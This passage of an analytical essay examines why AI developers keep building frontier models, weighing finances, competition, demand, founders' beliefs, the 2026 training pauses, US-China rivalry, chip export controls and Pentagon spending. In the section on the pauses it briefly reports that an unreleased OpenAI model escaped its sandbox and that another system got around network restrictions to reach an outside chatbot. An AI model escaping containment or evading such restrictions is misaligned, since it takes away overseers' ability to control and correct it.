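Friar soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out any federal bailout. He reasoned that the country had at least five major developers and that others would replace one that failed. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad business decisions. He added that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, which he considered a separate matter. The company had also asked the White House in October to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers.

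Sacks's argument was the reverse of the one Kurth attributed to Pentagon officials, who did not want to lose a bidder. But none of the major AI companies was going bankrupt in November 2025, so Sacks could easily refuse support. Congress rescued Lockheed when the company was close to collapse. The backstop dispute shows that OpenAI's finance chief saw the attraction of federal support, but it is poor evidence of what the government would do in a real crisis.

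### Competition, demand and belief

A developer with large bills and willing backers could still be building new models for other reasons. If bills are the main cause, it should keep building even when its rivals stop, and the developers with the largest bills relative to their income should try hardest to build the next model. Google doesn't fit that second prediction well, because it can pay for AI out of its advertising profits yet competes at the frontier with companies that have no such profits.

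Ordinary competition would explain Google's behavior. It also predicts that developers would slow down if they could be sure that their rivals would too. Several of their leaders have said this. According to Siddiqui, Altman told OpenAI's staff in September 2026 that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other companies. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's later argument that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing as a refusal to slow down on its own. The filing describes a business plan that depends on using AI to improve AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

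These statements are not conclusive, since executives look better blaming rivals than blaming their own company's contracts. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that companies face both kinds of pressure, because no company can slow the others and investors who have bet on speed will not let any of them slow down. If they are right about the investors, an agreement among the developers would not be enough to slow development.

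Only a joint slowdown that companies trusted could separate the two causes, and nobody has tried one. As with freezing the rival's weapons in Richardson's equation, competition would no longer add pressure, so any pressure that remained would have to come from something else.

Customer demand is a simpler explanation, and Anthropic's sales support it. They were 1,300 percent higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. But a company led by current demand should put customers first when computing capacity is short. Anthropic spent four times as much on research compute as on serving customers, and OpenAI turned away new Pro subscribers while still training stronger models. Both may have been preparing for what customers would want the next year. Demand explains the growth in computing capacity well, but it is a weaker explanation for why so much of that capacity goes to research.

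Unlike the other explanations, the founders' belief in the technology can account for how these companies began, since a new company has no data centers to keep busy and no customers to lose. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he entered AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medical research. He later helped found Anthropic on the theory that a careful developer could make the whole industry safer. He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

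If belief matters, founders should also be willing to give up income when they think safety requires it. Amodei says Anthropic has done this many times. He and his six co-founders are well placed to do so. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a single special share. Outside investors therefore cannot simply vote for a faster pace. But they can sell their shares or decline to buy new ones, and Anthropic, with $900.9 billion of obligations, may need to raise money from them again.

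### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work on new models during 2026, even though their costs continued. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

On September 20 another OpenAI system got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot outside its sandbox. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its strongest models until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. ChatGPT and the service that OpenAI sells to software developers ran as usual, the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), so OpenAI kept earning money from existing models. It also delayed the release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't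 quite meet the bar", OpenAI's head of safety systems said in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont 2026).

Anthropic delayed its next model without such a trigger. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had put off pretraining the model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

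The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will make much less difference to what AI can do. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026), the group estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although it suspects its model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is low because Anthropic did not stop its other research and development. Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones. The group expects that keeping to this wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

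These pauses rule out only an extreme version of the follow-on account, in which a developer cannot let its training computers go even a few weeks without a new model. Kurth's cases include much longer gaps, such as the four years that General Dynamics went without a major aircraft in production before the F-111.

They do not show that competition is weak either. A developer worried only about rivals might accept a delay of two or three days for better security, especially if theft of its model would help them. Anthropic's decision to act alone, without an incident to prompt it, fits best with Amodei's stated beliefs, but it required little sacrifice.

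A pause would be a better test if it lasted long enough to strain a developer's finances. Anthropic's obligations come to about $8 billion over six weeks at the first-year rate. It had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, and it could keep selling its existing models during a pause.

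## Rivalry with China and the domestic interests that invoke it

Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Many American executives and officials go further and claim that the United States and China are racing for AI supremacy and that one of them must win. This race narrative could be a cause of American AI development, a justification for what companies and agencies already wanted, or both. If rivalry is a cause, Americans would act differently if China dropped out of AI, whereas if it is only a justification, they would do much the same and give other reasons for it.

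### Who promoted the race narrative

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim traced the narrative's history in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026). Liu, a journalist, drew on that research for Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article quotes specialists on Chinese policy and cites congressional testimony, advertisements, policy submissions, contracts, grants and officials' previous jobs. Such evidence shows who made the argument and what they asked for, but not whether officials would have decided differently without that argument.

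Liu's account begins in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology companies soon cited China in arguments against regulation. In 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

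In 2024, opponents of California's SB 1047 made a similar case. The bill would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

When the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to justify every proposal, including faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. Anthropic and Google also appealed to international competition in their comments, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

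In each case, companies or investors stood to gain from what they asked for. That is a good reason to check their argument, but it doesn't make it false. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 urging a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. He may have been promoting an investment, or he may have bet on what he believed.

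It is also hard to show that the argument changed any decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, but his objection in the veto message was that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. President Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order on his first day in office, before OpenAI sent its comments, so the administration already leaned toward the company's position.

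Liu cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Altman said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

Specialists disagree about how much invoking rivalry with China achieves in Washington. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu that people there can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. Edelman, a guest in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, doubted that the race motivates most American policy, although some people on both sides certainly believe in it.

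### The split over chip exports

Companies that invoke the race disagree about how to win it. Anthropic supports strict controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Nvidia, the leading designer of those chips, calls the controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

Each company's position suits its business. Export controls cost Nvidia sales, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and loses little directly when they can't buy chips. A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted tighter controls, even though Amazon owns part of Anthropic.

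Industry interest therefore can't be treated as a single cause of American chip policy, because companies' interests conflict. Its effect depends on which companies have influence, and when. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when developers of language models had little commercial importance. Liu connects the controls to a group of researchers and officials, some of whom had worked on catastrophic risks.

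The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how concern about the misuse of AI in general turned into concern about China, which officials feared would gain a strategic advantage if it reached AGI first. Fear of China looks more like a cause of the export controls here than an excuse for them, since the controls cost American chipmakers money.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) recounts how American policy then changed direction. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended the controls to much of the world. Within four months, under Trump, it announced that it would rescind the new framework because of the burden on industry and the damage to diplomatic relations. In December 2025 the administration allowed Nvidia to sell its high-end H200 AI chips to approved customers in China under a revenue-sharing arrangement. Gupta and Reddie argue that the purpose of the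 controls drifted from security toward industrial competitiveness because officials had never defined the "weaponization" of AI they wanted to prevent.

Both administrations believed they were competing with China. That belief can explain their shared aim of keeping American developers ahead, but it can't by itself explain why one restricted chip sales to China and the other allowed them. Nvidia and Anthropic can both argue that the policies they favor would keep American developers ahead, but anyone who proposes slowing down has to explain why that would not mean losing to China.

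### How far China is racing

Amodei has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay he described an "entente" strategy, in which allied countries would expand their AI quickly and deny rivals the best chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Those that refused would face a superior AI-equipped military.

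The strategy works only if a lead lasts. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI knowledge leaks too quickly for that. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that its o1 model could solve problems better by reasoning at length before it answered. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. The one possible exception Arbel and Tokson acknowledge is AI that improves itself, which could compound a small lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to limit it. Amodei's case is much stronger if they are wrong about those limits.

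The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money to pursue it than their American rivals. According to Liu, Zhipu raised around $2 billion from its investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

The Chinese government's plans prioritize wide adoption of AI. Its AI+ Initiative, which Liu calls the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its main aims are to spread AI through industry, raise growth and ease the country's demographic problems. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the government promised only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Liu also found no concerted move to centralize the country's computing capacity, which a large state AGI project would need.

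These plans are good evidence that Beijing is not in the race that many in Washington describe, though American policy may be part of the reason. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that Chinese developers have too few advanced chips and too little capital to bet everything on computing power. A government that wanted AGI but couldn't get the chips might also emphasize adoption and efficiency, so China's restraint may not last if its chip supply improves.

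The American and Chinese governments do respond to each other. In the summer of 2025, after years of American export controls, Beijing summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its chips, which Nvidia denied. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) expected China to push harder for self-sufficiency as a result. The United States went further in November 2026 with a rule that, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Those companies had been using Nvidia chips abroad without importing them.

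Rivalry with China is real enough to shape policy on chips, but it explains less about how fast American developers move. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the actual race to AGI is between mostly American companies. China would have to be very close behind to put as much pressure on OpenAI as Anthropic does.

### The Pentagon as a customer

Government agencies have their own reasons to invoke China. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper warned of China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military on AI. According to Liu, the Pentagon's budget request for AI then rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

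Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks military spending on AI is too small for an arms race. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two or more comparable countries raise military spending abnormally fast because they are competing with each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and described the rivalry as a competition over who adopts AI best.

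Wallace's definition also excludes growth that comes from domestic forces outside the rivalry. A buildup caused by contractors or the armed services would not be an arms race, however large it became, so spending figures alone can't show whether a buildup is an arms race.

The figures have also changed since Scharre wrote. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) reported the first dedicated budget line for AI and autonomy, most of it for drones. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and tests drones and the software that coordinates them. The group had received $225.9 million the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The Pentagon also asked for $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing, as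 Edwards (2026) reported in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*.

| Fiscal year | Spending covered | Amount | Share of defense budget or request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI research and development, estimated | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| 2026 | AI and autonomy, requested | $13.4 billion | 1.3% |
| 2027 | Autonomous warfare group, requested | $54.6 billion | 3.6% |
| 2027 | AI supercomputing, requested | $29.5 billion | 2.0% |

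The rows cover different things, so they show the scale of the spending better than its growth. The largest sum, $54.6 billion, is mostly uncertain because the Pentagon put only $1 billion of it in its regular budget and left the rest to a separate reconciliation bill. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion through reconciliation in October 2026. Later that month, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that the bill might not pass.

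The bill could also determine whether the American increase passes the threshold in Wallace's test. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that the whole $1.5 trillion defense request was 42 percent above the current year's budget. That is far above the threshold, but without the $350 billion that depends on reconciliation, the increase would be about 9 percent before adjusting for inflation, just below it. Even with full approval, it would be unclear whether China was raising its spending as fast and whether the American increase would last more than a year.

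In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that if the bill failed, the department could pay for cheap autonomous weapons by giving up some sophisticated conventional ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). That would break from the military habit that Gansler described in 1977.

The Pentagon is still a minor customer for the leading AI developers. In 2025 it made awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites these awards as evidence of military interest in AI. Anthropic's sales averaged about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so its full award would equal little more than one day's revenue.

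Private investment is also far larger than the Pentagon's planned spending. According to Altiorem's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, the biggest cloud companies spent at least $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and might spend $700 billion in 2026. The Pentagon's supercomputing request is about 4 percent of that 2026 amount.

Defense suppliers such as Palantir and Scale AI have more at stake in military budgets, like the contractors Kurth described. Both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million. Their lobbying may help explain why the Pentagon buys more AI software, but it can't explain the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on commercial data centers.

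### How talk of a race could start one

Small military contracts may matter more to Beijing than to the companies that win them. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a commercial laboratory, as an extension of American state power. Chatham House (2026) expects closer ties between commercial and military AI to increase distrust between countries.

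Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that distrust could turn talk of an AI race into a real one. They do not think China is clearly racing toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and they doubt that the United States is consistently doing so, since it has repeatedly loosened its export controls on chips. But if American leaders keep saying that the winner will dominate the world, Chinese leaders may decide that they cannot risk losing.

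Arbel and Tokson's warning rests on the security dilemma, in which one country's attempts to make itself safer leave another less safe. American officials announce a race and fund it, and Chinese officials see a threat and speed up their own work. The Americans then cite the Chinese effort as proof that they were right. Arbel and Tokson think the race metaphor creates this dilemma, because each round of investment is treated as evidence that the next is needed.

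There is a little evidence that the first steps have happened. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. But eight months later, Beijing still used cautious language about general AI in its Five-Year Plan, so if the narrative was pushing China into a race, the effect had not reached its published plans.

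A change in those plans would be the clearest sign, especially if Chinese leaders cited American talk of dominance as their reason. For example, Beijing might set a deadline for AGI, take control of private computing capacity for a national project, or put its leading developers under military secrecy.

The timing of such a change would also matter, because China may react to American actions as well as American rhetoric. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect from American controls and Chinese countermeasures, which could happen even if nobody in Washington mentioned a race. The best evidence that the race narrative was responsible would be China speeding up while the rhetoric was growing but the controls were not. The months after the United States approved H200 sales came close to those conditions, but the November 2026 rule ended them. If China speeds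 up in 2027, it may be reacting to the loss of chips.
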